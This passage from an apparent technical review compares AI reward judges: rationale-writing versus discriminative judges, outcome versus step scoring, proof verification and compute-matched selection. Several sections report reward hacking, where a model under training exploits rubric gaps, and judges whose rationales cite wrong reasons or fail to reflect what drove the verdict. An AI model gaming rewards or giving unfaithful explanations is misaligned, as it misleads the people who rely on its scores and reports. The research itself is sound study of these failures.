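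The researchers trained judges on about 420,000 pairs, some with human or model preferences and others with automatically checked answers. They also trained a control, DirectJudge, on the same data and backbones to name the better answer without writing a rationale. This comparison is one of the cleaner tests of what a rationale adds. With 32 billion parameters, the judge that wrote rationales scored 91.2% on RewardBench and the control scored 90.4%. The judge that wrote rationales led by 98.3% to 90.9% on reasoning questions, but the control led by 85.1% to 81.1% on difficult chat questions. However, the backbones had already learned to reason at length before answering, which may have put the control at a disadvantage.

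Huang and colleagues added a warm-up before reinforcement learning. They selected 707 difficult and varied comparisons, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write rationales, and fine-tuned the judge on these. Without the warm-up, their Llama judge reached 80.8% on RewardBench instead of 84.1%. In the table above, reinforcement learning also scores well above fine-tuning on correct rationales alone. Huang and colleagues attribute this to learning from mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes the judge less likely to write rationales like those that failed, whereas consensus filtering discards them.

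The value of a rationale on reasoning questions seems to depend heavily on the model that writes it. Think-J and a discriminative judge were compared on two backbones, and both learned from the same preferences each time. On reasoning questions, Think-J scored 80.4% to the discriminative judge's 61.4% with Qwen, but 77.8% to its 91.8% with Llama. These results complicate the idea that rationales always help most on reasoning questions.

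### Judges that write their own criteria

A judge needs different criteria for a proof than for a letter of condolence, and some judges write these criteria themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues first tested whether this works with prompting alone. On difficult chat questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was almost unchanged when it wrote its own principles, at 75.9% against 76.1% without them. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct judgements, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The weaker Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the selected ones. Selecting principles by using the known answers inflates the accuracy, but the result suggested that a judge could gain from learning which principles to write.

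Their method for teaching this is Self-Principled Critique Tuning ("critique" here means the judge's rationale). It has two stages:

1. The model reads a question and one or more answers, writes principles and a rationale, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The developers discard attempts that score the answers wrongly, along with questions that the model gets right every time, and fine-tune it on the rest.
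2. In reinforcement learning, the judge gets +1 if its highest score goes to the best answer and −1 otherwise. Principles that tend to lead to correct scores become more common.

The resulting judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, averaged 69.9% across four benchmark scores, and 67.5% when the researchers removed the principles. When they summed its scores over 32 samples, each with its own principles, the average rose to 71.0%. They then trained a discriminative judge to rate the samples, and keeping only the better half raised the average to 72.8%.

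A discriminative judge built on the same backbone, and trained on as much of the same data as its format allowed, averaged 68.6%. It did better than the single-sample DeepSeek-GRM on questions with checkable answers (66.7% to 59.8%) but much worse on RMB, a broader test of helpfulness and harmlessness (57.9% to 69.0%). The principles may help most when it is unclear what a good answer looks like.

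*RM-R1* (2025) describes a related family of judges that categorise the task, write a rubric (a list of criteria) and then assess the answers against it. Training starts with rationales from stronger models and continues with reinforcement learning. The researchers report that removing the categorisation or either stage of training made the judge worse. Rubrics also create a new target for reward hacking. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of reward models that a model under training can exploit gaps in a rubric to raise its score without improving its answers overall.

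### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict is outcome scoring applied to the judge. It rewards a correct verdict even if the reasoning behind it is bad, just as it marks the pupil's 16/64 = 1/4 correct.

In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One answer is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list, and the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its rationale cites the bullet points. The same rationale could lead it to prefer a clinical answer in another comparison if that answer had the bullet points.

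To measure how common this is, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for each comparison, based on the known label or on reviewers' comments. Gemini then checked whether each judge's rationale contained the decisive reason. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* picked the right answer 74.7% of the time, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts came with a rationale that failed the check. Qwen3-14B, with only a prompt, was about as accurate at 74.1% and failed the check less often, at 40.0%. Extended reasoning also helped here even where it barely changed accuracy. On RewardBench 2, it cut the failure rate from 10.3% to 3.4% for GPT-5. (Gemini 3 Pro itself had a failure rate of 1.7%, but it was being compared with its own reference rationales.)

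Lai and colleagues also used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests while the one trained with the *Reward Reasoning Model* judge collapsed. The judges differ in more than their rationales, so this comparison alone can't show whether the rationales caused the difference.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training on verdicts can damage rationales. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human reviewers' explanations into separate reasons and counted how many of them a judge also gave. After reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, that share fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The training rewarded only the verdict, which a judge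 can often get right without checking the answers carefully.

Lai and colleagues saw the same decline in a 14-billion-parameter judge, whose failure rate on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, though an 8-billion-parameter judge hardly changed.

Both groups remedied this by rewarding the rationale as well as the verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the human reasons, so a judge had to do well on both. The share of human reasons the judge gave rose to 37%. Changing only the reward raised a 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, from 75.7% to 82.0%. This gain in accuracy matters more than the match with human reasons, because a judge can have a good reason that no reviewer wrote down. *Judging the Justification* (2026) compares rationales that reach the same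 correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer those with valid, well-supported reasons, without using reference rationales.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually implies a model that hides its aims, and their experiments don't show a judge doing this. A judge that has learned a shortcut would produce the same results.

### Contradictions and disagreements

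A verdict can also contradict the rationale before it, as Claude Opus 4's did in the Aunt Dahlia example. Training can make this worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the rationale, the judge learned to write good reasons followed by verdicts that didn't fit them. The verdict no longer affected the reward, so training didn't push the judge to match it to the rationale.

Hybrid judges such as CLoud, whose scores come from a separate output layer, have a less obvious version of the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that sampling eight rationales from CLoud improved its average by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. CLoud's rationales varied a lot between samples but its scores hardly changed, so reading a rationale would give a poor idea of where the score came from.

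Repeated samples can also disagree. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a solution contains an algebra mistake, and in the rationale they print, the judge finds it and answers "No". But the average score over all 32 rationales was 0.438, about what it would be if 14 had firmly accepted the solution and the rest had firmly rejected it. The printed rationale alone makes the judge seem far more certain than it was.

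Averaging over several rationales helps when their errors are independent. If each rationale has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, taking a majority over 16 samples raised the smaller judge's RewardBench accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8%, and the larger one's from 91.2% to 91.9%. But samples from one model share its biases. If most of them favour bullet points, more samples will make the score more stable without making it more accurate.

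### Does the rationale show what drove the verdict?

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) defines faithfulness as whether an explanation reflects how a decision was made. A faithful explanation can still give bad reasons. If bullet points swayed the judge of the two replies about the presentation, its rationale was faithful and revealed a flaw in its judging. If a judge was swayed by bullet points but wrote about empathy instead, it would pass Lai and colleagues' check, and the flaw would be harder to detect.

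A generative judge writes its rationale before its verdict, so the rationale can influence the verdict. It doesn't have to, because the text under review is still in the model's input and can affect the verdict directly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* reviews earlier studies, which found that models leave hints and biasing features that changed their answers out of their written reasoning, and that they rely on that reasoning to different degrees.

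In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a model write two paraphrases of the same summary, so that neither was really better. They labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, then asked five small open models to judge which was better and why. After the judges answered, the researchers told them that the labels were the wrong way round. The summaries stayed the same, but the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

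The explanations sometimes followed the labels even when the verdict didn't. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations used language that fitted the labels, compared with 10% or less for three of the other models. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first, so these explanations could only have been justifications after the fact. But asking the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding didn't help much, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts.

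A stricter procedure did help. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, and could not edit them. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone. Under this procedure it changed only 5% to 22% of its verdicts after the labels were corrected. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they studied only summaries and only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also report some contrary results, in which false labels alone barely pushed the verdict-first judges towards the answer the labels favoured. They add that a judge which ignores labels could still be unfaithful in other ways.

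Faithfulness is hard to measure. Many studies plant a hint in the input and count a chain of thought as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the text doesn't acknowledge it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It can also mention the hint without being faithful, because a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. Acknowledgements are also hard to detect. One automated checker in that study agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real.

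The common claim that generative judges are more interpretable is therefore only partly right. *RM-R1* makes the claim for its own judges and adds that they faithfully follow their criteria. Yet when Lai and colleagues tested two of these judges on HelpSteer3, 33% and 51% of the correct verdicts came with rationales that failed the check. A reader can't take a correct verdict as a sign of sound reasons, though these failures don't prove that the rationales are unfaithful.

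A rationale is more useful as a list of claims to check than as a record of how the judge decided. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared two judges of advertisements that had to stay under 100 characters. Both judges preferred the same set of advertisements. OpenAI's o3 wrote that the rejected set broke the limit, which anyone can confirm by counting. The smaller o3-mini praised the winning set for its emojis and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the heading was true. To tell which rationale to trust, a reader has to check the advertisements but doesn't need to know what happened inside either model.

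## Scoring whole solutions versus single steps

Discriminative and generative judges can both use either outcome scoring or step scoring, and the usual advice has been to score the steps. Liu and colleagues conclude in their 2025 survey that step scoring is better for ranking several solutions to the same problem because it gives more detailed feedback. But most of the evidence came from mathematics, and Lee and colleagues point out that studies rarely compared judges built on the same backbone model. They make that comparison in their own study and extend it to 14 domains.

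### Four judges on shared backbones

Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of judge:

- A discriminative outcome judge reads the whole solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct.
- A discriminative step judge outputs a probability for every step, and the lowest becomes the solution's score.
- A generative outcome judge writes a rationale about the whole solution and then answers "Yes" or "No".
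- A generative step judge writes a rationale, marks each step correct or incorrect until it finds a mistake, and then answers "Yes" or "No".

The generative judges compute their scores as GenRM does, averaging over 16 rationales in mathematics and 10 in other domains. The outcome judges also receive the steps as input, but they are trained with only one label per solution.

For mathematics, the researchers trained models with backbones of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on PRM800K, a dataset of solutions with human labels for the steps. They tested the models on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if any, and on best-of-N selection with up to 16 solutions per problem.

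The wider comparison used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in domains such as law, history, health and engineering. The training data had about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled the steps because labelling them by hand in so many fields would be expensive. The main backbone had 14 billion parameters, and two backbones with 8 billion gave the same pattern.

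### Results in mathematics and across domains

The mathematics results matched the usual advice. Generative judges picked better solutions than discriminative judges did, and step scoring helped the discriminative judge. With the smallest backbone, the discriminative outcome judge did worse than a majority vote. The generative outcome judge did slightly better than the generative step judge.

Across the 14 domains the pattern changed. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each 14-billion-parameter judge picked from 16 solutions:

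| Writer of the solutions | One solution | Majority vote | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative step | Generative outcome | Generative step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
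| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The generative outcome judge won in every row, by 2 to 5 points over the next best. Step scoring no longer helped the discriminative judge. Lee and colleagues call the generative step judge "not competitive", which is a little harsh at N = 16, where it was about level with the discriminative judges. When choosing from only four solutions, though, it trailed both of them with every writer. It was also far slower. The discriminative judges took 0.0005 seconds per solution, the generative step judge 0.0306 and the generative outcome judge 0.0571. (The next section compares judges at a fixed budget.)

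The generative outcome judge also came first on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that none of the judges had trained on. On medical and legal exam questions, both generative judges clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative judges also seemed to need less data. When the researchers trained each judge on a single domain, the discriminative judges got much worse and the generative ones changed little. However, some of the generative judges' advantage may come from training on rationales written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, since the discriminative judges had only labels.

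*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports a different result for generative judges. When models judged their own work in mathematics and coding, checking the process consistently beat checking the outcome. The paper attributes this to guessing by judges that check only the outcome. That explanation wouldn't apply to Lee and colleagues' outcome judge, which can examine every step before giving a single verdict.

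### Why long solutions are hard for step judges

Suppose a step judge recognises each correct step with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent. A solution with 30 correct steps then passes with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so the judge would reject nearly half of such solutions. With five steps, the probability of passing is about 0.90. An outcome judge makes a single decision, so its errors don't accumulate in this way, although a long solution may still be harder to judge as a whole.

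Lee and colleagues turn this into theorems. They treat the probability that a solution is correct as a product of step probabilities and measure the error in the logarithm of the judge's score, which turns the product into a sum. For a discriminative step judge, they prove that

expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

The theorem assumes that the judge's error over T steps has an average variance of at least σ² per step. Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and nearby errors can partly cancel, with a covariance no lower than −ρ. The theorem also assumes that σ² is greater than 2kρ, so the cancelling can't remove all the noise. With invented values of σ² = 0.01, k = 2 and ρ = 0.001, the squared error is at least 0.006T, or 0.06 for 10 steps and 0.18 for 30. A generative step judge samples its rationales randomly, which adds variance τ² per step and raises the bound to (σ² + τ²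 − 2kρ) × T.

A third theorem bounds the error of outcome judges, and the bound doesn't depend on T. But the theorem assumes that the error's variance has a bound that doesn't depend on length, which is most of what one would want to prove. The theorems show how step errors can accumulate, but they don't establish whether real outcome judges stay accurate on long solutions.

The researchers tested that by sorting solutions into eight groups by length, from one or two steps up to 14 or more. As solutions got longer, both step judges got considerably worse relative to the outcome judges. Across domains, the generative step judge gained less over majority vote where solutions were longer, with a correlation of −0.61. The discriminative step judge showed practically no relationship, with a correlation of −0.06. The outcome judges had positive correlations of 0.32 and 0.40, but with only 14 domains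 these could easily be due to chance.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

The theorems also assume that a solution with a correct final step has no earlier mistakes. This assumption fails in 15.3% of ProcessBench cases, where the final answer is right but at least one step is wrong.

Both step judges did particularly badly on these cases. Their training treats everything after the first mistake as wrong, and the generative one stops checking there, so neither can give credit for a later correction. Moving from the 1.5-billion-parameter to the 7-billion-parameter backbone improved the outcome judges but made the step judges worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may follow the rule in their training data more closely.

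The outcome judges might have memorised the answers to well-known problems. To test this, the researchers kept the last step of each solution and replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The judges' accuracy fell sharply, so they had been using the earlier steps.

The step judges may have been right to reject some of these solutions. Lee and colleagues describe them as "aha" moments, in which the writer notices an error and fixes it, but their definition covers any solution with a wrong step and a right answer, including the pupil's 16/64 = 1/4. A step judge that rejects the pupil's solution has judged the reasoning correctly, but this test counts the rejection as a mistake. The share of true recoveries is therefore at most 15.3%.

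Accepting a lucky answer does little harm in best-of-N, where the user mainly wants the answer, but in training it can teach bad reasoning. *PRIME* (2026) compares training two models on rewards for correct answers alone with training them on rewards that also depend on sound reasoning. Average accuracy was higher when the reward included reasoning, at 41.7% versus 37.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 47.1% versus 43.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The answers-only reward came from comparing final answers, so the experiment doesn't show that step judges beat outcome judges that read the whole solution.

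### Noisy labels and missing long examples

Labeling a whole solution by its outcome requires only a known answer, but labeling a step requires someone to judge it. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to avoid paying people to do this, in which a model continues from a given step several times and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step gets 0.75. This score measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is correct. A correct step can score low if the rest of the problem is hard, and a wrong step can score high if the model easily fixes the mistake.

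In the 14-domain data, the labelling model received the correct answer and had to identify the first step that was wrong, off-topic or hard to verify. To study label noise, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped human labels in PRM800K. The discriminative step judge was very sensitive to the flipped labels, while the generative step judge was much more robust.

Random noise therefore doesn't readily explain why the generative step judge fell behind outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the consensus filter that selects its training rationales. An outcome judge's rationale only has to reach one correct verdict, but a step judge's rationale has to match the label of every step up to the first mistake. If the model that writes the rationales matches each step label 90% of the time, about 59% of rationales for five-step solutions pass the filter, but only 12% of those for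 twenty-step solutions do.

In the actual data, filtering kept 51% of the rationales for the outcome judge and 28% for the step judge. In engineering, where solutions are long, it kept only 13.5% for the step judge. The step judge's training data therefore had a smaller share of long solutions than the test set. This mismatch tended to be larger in domains where the judge gained less over majority vote (a correlation of −0.63).

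This explanation is plausible but less well established than the ranking of the four judges, because attempts to fix the problem helped little. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the rationales and removed about a third of the mismatch in length, but the step judge's accuracy in picking from 16 solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, compared with 70.0% for the generative outcome judge. Relabelling the steps with a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also gave 64.8%. The outcome judge also had the advantage of more training data, with about 172,000 rationales compared with about 94,000 for the step judge.

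The study has other limits. Lee and colleagues trained every judge by supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for the reinforcement-learning methods in the previous section. They trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the backbones unchanged. None of the judges could use tools such as a calculator or a program. Because the questions across the 14 domains are multiple choice, a bad argument can still end at the right option, and training on outcome labels rewards a judge for accepting it. Lee and colleagues still recommend discriminative step judges when solutions are short, the labels are clean and time is limited.

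### Judges of written proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a known one, and a single false step can invalidate it, so step scoring might suit proofs better than scoring whole solutions.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested this on 429 competition proofs that experts had graded. They used the same untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B, in two ways. In one it judged the whole proof. In the other it split the proof into steps, judged each step with the rest in view, and accepted the proof only if every step passed. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that were correct, and recall is the share of correct proofs that the judge accepted:

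| Method | Precision | Recall | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 73.6% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Every step must pass | 89.4% | 36.4% | 85.1% |
| Whole proof, stricter prompt | 95.0% | 26.2% | not given |

The fall in recall is consistent with errors compounding across steps. A judge that passes each sound step 90% of the time would accept only 35% of correct ten-step proofs. In the last row, however, a stricter prompt had a similar effect without scoring the steps separately, so step scoring may work partly by making the judge stricter. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses "strictness" for a judge's overall tendency to accept or reject steps. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds a similar trade-off when several judgements of a proof are combined, with a unanimity requirement improving precision and a majority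 vote improving recall.

A strict judge may find real gaps but give them too much weight. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a model's grades with those of graduate and undergraduate assistants. On a part of a problem that depended on earlier parts, the two groups of assistants agreed about the quality of 93% of the solutions, while the model agreed with each group on only 33%. The model often found genuine mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did, and it marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip.

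Research proofs leave out even more. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) introduces an agent that rewrites each step in more detail and lists the earlier statements and outside results it uses. The agent must confirm any flaw on a second check, and it accepts a proof only after verifying every step. In a test on only 21 proofs, it rejected all ten invalid ones, just two more than a judge that assessed each proof as a whole. But it failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs. In one, it wouldn't assume that a certain group was linear, which specialists take for granted.

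Judges can also be too lenient. Mahdavi and colleagues gave GPT-5 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and it accepted seven. When correct proofs are this rare, even a fairly accurate judge can end up accepting only wrong ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a grading system with three judges. Because judges tend to be too generous, the system takes the lowest of their scores when they roughly agree, and people still reviewed every solution by hand.

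Leniency is also the main problem in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 solutions to recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, counting a step as correct only if the solution justifies it properly. The best discriminative step judge, with 72 billion parameters, had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench for finding the first mistake, but it scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. Weak judges failed because they marked nearly every step as correct. This may be partly because many step judges are trained to predict whether a step could lead to the right answer, which is a lower standard than a proof requires.

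GPT-5, a generative judge given only a prompt, scored 69.7 on the same task. Its large lead over the discriminative judge may not come from being generative, because GPT-5 is also a much stronger model. Qwen2.5-72B, a generative judge from the same family as the discriminative one and about the same size, scored only 16.4 with a prompt. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's form either, because only the discriminative judge had special training. But it suggests that much of GPT-5's lead comes from its stronger underlying model.

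Benchmarks of proofs can be misleading. On another set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a proof only if it contained a line of dashes and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1% of the time, against 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The models that wrote the proofs often got geometry problems wrong, and the ones that wrote the most correct proofs tended to separate sections with dashes.

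Assigning partial credit is harder than accepting or rejecting a proof. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into solutions to six olympiad problems, producing 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count for more. Two experts agreed at 0.76. All fourteen models scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. They also had four older judges, two scoring outcomes and two scoring steps, pick the best of 16 gradings. The judges' picks beat a majority vote in only 2 of 16 comparisons. The judges were not built to assess gradings, so this is weak evidence about either kind of scoring.

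### Checking parts without rejecting too much

Checking a proof in parts can work better than the results so far suggest. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) first have a model rewrite the proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the results that module relies on are correct. Finally, a calibration step covering all the objections is used to identify the serious ones.

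In one example, a proof shows that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. In a later lemma, this is taken to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The mistake is easy to miss in a long proof but much easier to see when the premise and conclusion are side by side.

On Hard2Verify, this method and a judge of the original proof both found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs, but the method flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 known errors, a single run of the method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary judge, at almost the same precision. Both methods used the same model, but the modular method makes many more calls to it.

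Grading each original step on its own did worse than the full method, and so did leaving out calibration. This fits the earlier results, in which Mahdavi and colleagues' step judge rejected a proof after any objection. Calibration can dismiss harmless objections, and the rewriting gives the judge necessary premises that an isolated step often lacks.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the idea only on mathematics, but they expect it to work in other fields with explicit premises and conclusions. It might help less with a conceptual argument. The argument about Aunt Dahlia is already short and clearly divided, and splitting it further wouldn't settle whether its second premise is purely descriptive.

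## Which judge gives more accuracy for the same computing cost

Lee and colleagues gave every judge the same 16 solutions, although their generative outcome judge took roughly 100 times as long per solution as the discriminative judges. Someone using a discriminative judge could use the time saved to sample more solutions. A fair comparison therefore gives each method the same total computing time for producing and judging solutions.

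### Counting solutions and rationales together

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared generative judges with majority vote on this basis. The same model wrote the solutions and the rationales, so the cost depends only on how much text it wrote:

C = S(1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of rationales per solution, and λ is the length of a rationale relative to a solution. For the fine-tuned judges, λ was 2. If writing one solution takes one unit of compute, then writing a solution and 32 rationales for it takes 65 units. Writing and judging four solutions therefore takes 260 units, slightly more than a majority vote over 256 solutions.

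The generative judge matched majority vote with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed more computation once Singhi and colleagues counted the rationales. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, the judge needed 8 times as much computation to match majority vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, it needed 4 times as much to match the vote and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%. These tests used 128 problems or fewer, so the small gains are uncertain.

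Generative judging was most useful on hard problems, where it gave a relative improvement of up to 30% over majority vote. Majority vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so further gains required spending computation on something else. A fine-tuned judge needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that a prompted judge needed to reach the same accuracy.

As the computing budget grows, the numbers of solutions and of rationales per solution should both increase, but the number of solutions should increase faster. In the fitted curves, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of rationales per solution as C^0.39, where C is the computing budget. With ten times the budget, the best allocation is therefore about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each.

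### Combining a judge's scores with a majority vote

Majority vote ignores the quality of the solutions, and best-of-N ignores how many of them agree. Montgomery and colleagues tested two rules that use both kinds of information. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Pessimistic voting comes from Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*. It takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty, which is larger for answers that few solutions reach:

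value of answer a = r̄ₐ − α ln N / (nₐ + 1)

Here r̄ₐ is the average score of the solutions that reach answer a, nₐ is their number, N is the number of all solutions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose eight solutions to a problem reach three different answers, and α is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Total score | Average score | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
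| 12 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Majority vote picks 12, though the judge gives those solutions low scores. Best-of-N picks 20 based on a single score. Both combined rules pick 15.

When α is 0, pessimistic voting uses only the average score, and when α is very large it becomes a majority vote. Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5 for their small judge. Shi and Jin set it to 0.1 for Heimdall, a stronger judge that can also average over several rationales.

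### A small discriminative judge against a large generative one

Montgomery and colleagues compared their 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative judge with Heimdall, a generative judge with 32 billion parameters. The main test was AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model Heimdall was built from, wrote the solutions. Reinforcement learning on verdicts had raised Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%.

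The first results concern the discriminative judge alone. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 32 solutions per problem:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
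| Pessimistic voting | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The judge was less accurate than majority vote on all three mathematics tests when used alone. Combining the two was more accurate than majority vote alone on every test, including GPQA's science questions, even though the judge was trained only on mathematics.

This improvement took very little extra computation. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations on average, and scoring them with the discriminative judge took 4.1 × 10¹⁴. Having Heimdall write one rationale for each solution took 3.1 × 10¹⁶, more than generating the solutions. With the computation needed to generate 32 solutions and judge each once with Heimdall, a user could generate about 80 solutions and score them all with the discriminative judge.

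The discriminative judge with voting was more accurate than Heimdall with voting by 6.1 percentage points when each used 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. Heimdall did best with two rationales per solution, which let it overtake the discriminative judge at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. At the average operation counts above, that is enough for roughly 34 solutions with discriminative scores, or nine solutions with two rationales each. With one rationale per solution, Heimdall never overtook the discriminative judge, even with 128 solutions.

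Montgomery and colleagues highlight a larger lead of 15.3 points for the discriminative judge, measured when each method had 13.8 minutes on one graphics processor. Their timings imply that Heimdall had only about two solutions per problem to choose from, while the discriminative judge had about 16. The processor can generate four solutions almost as fast as one, but Heimdall can't start judging until they are finished. With 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to judge about four solutions, the lead fell to 2.8 points, so the 15.3-point lead is mostly an effect of the tight time limit.

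Large budgets favour the generative judge because majority voting stops improving. In Shi and Jin's own experiments on AIME 2025, majority voting levelled off at 70%, while Heimdall with pessimistic voting reached 83.3%. The Heimdall result used 256 solutions per problem and 64 rationales per solution, or more than 16,000 rationales per problem. On four problems only one of the 256 solutions was correct, so majority voting had almost no chance of selecting it, and Heimdall selected it on one of the four.

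### How far the comparison carries

The two judges differ in size as well as form. Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters, and computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so writing the rationale accounts for a factor of only about 3.5 in the 76-fold difference in computation. A discriminative judge with 32 billion parameters would lose much of the computational advantage, though it would still avoid slow token-by-token writing. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of such a judge, or of a generative judge with 1.5 billion parameters. Both judges were trained for the task, which removes one common confound, but they learned from different data by different methods.

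*SWE-World* (2026), which compares judges of software fixes, reports that a generative judge with 32 billion parameters kept improving as the number of candidates rose to eight, while a discriminative judge with 14 billion levelled off at around five. Predicting a test report for each fix before scoring it may well help the generative judge, but that judge is also more than twice the size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of size.

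The crossover point also depends on the model that writes the solutions. The model in this experiment dates from early 2025 and solved about half the problems on its first attempt. A model that rarely finds the right answer needs more samples before any judge can help. If the model is nearly always right, a judge can improve accuracy only slightly. The figure of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations is therefore specific to these models and this test.

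For arguments, the bigger obstacle is that voting requires answers that can be matched. Two solutions that both end in 34 agree, but two critiques of utilitarianism may make the same objection in different words, or different objections that share a conclusion. Shi and Jin note that even grouping mathematical proofs isn't straightforward. Without groups, the discriminative judge has to use best-of-N, which scored 5.8 points below majority vote on AIME 2025 but 8.9 points above a single unselected solution. A judge that needs little computation could therefore be useful for choosing among arguments, but the equal-compute result doesn't show that it would beat a generative one.

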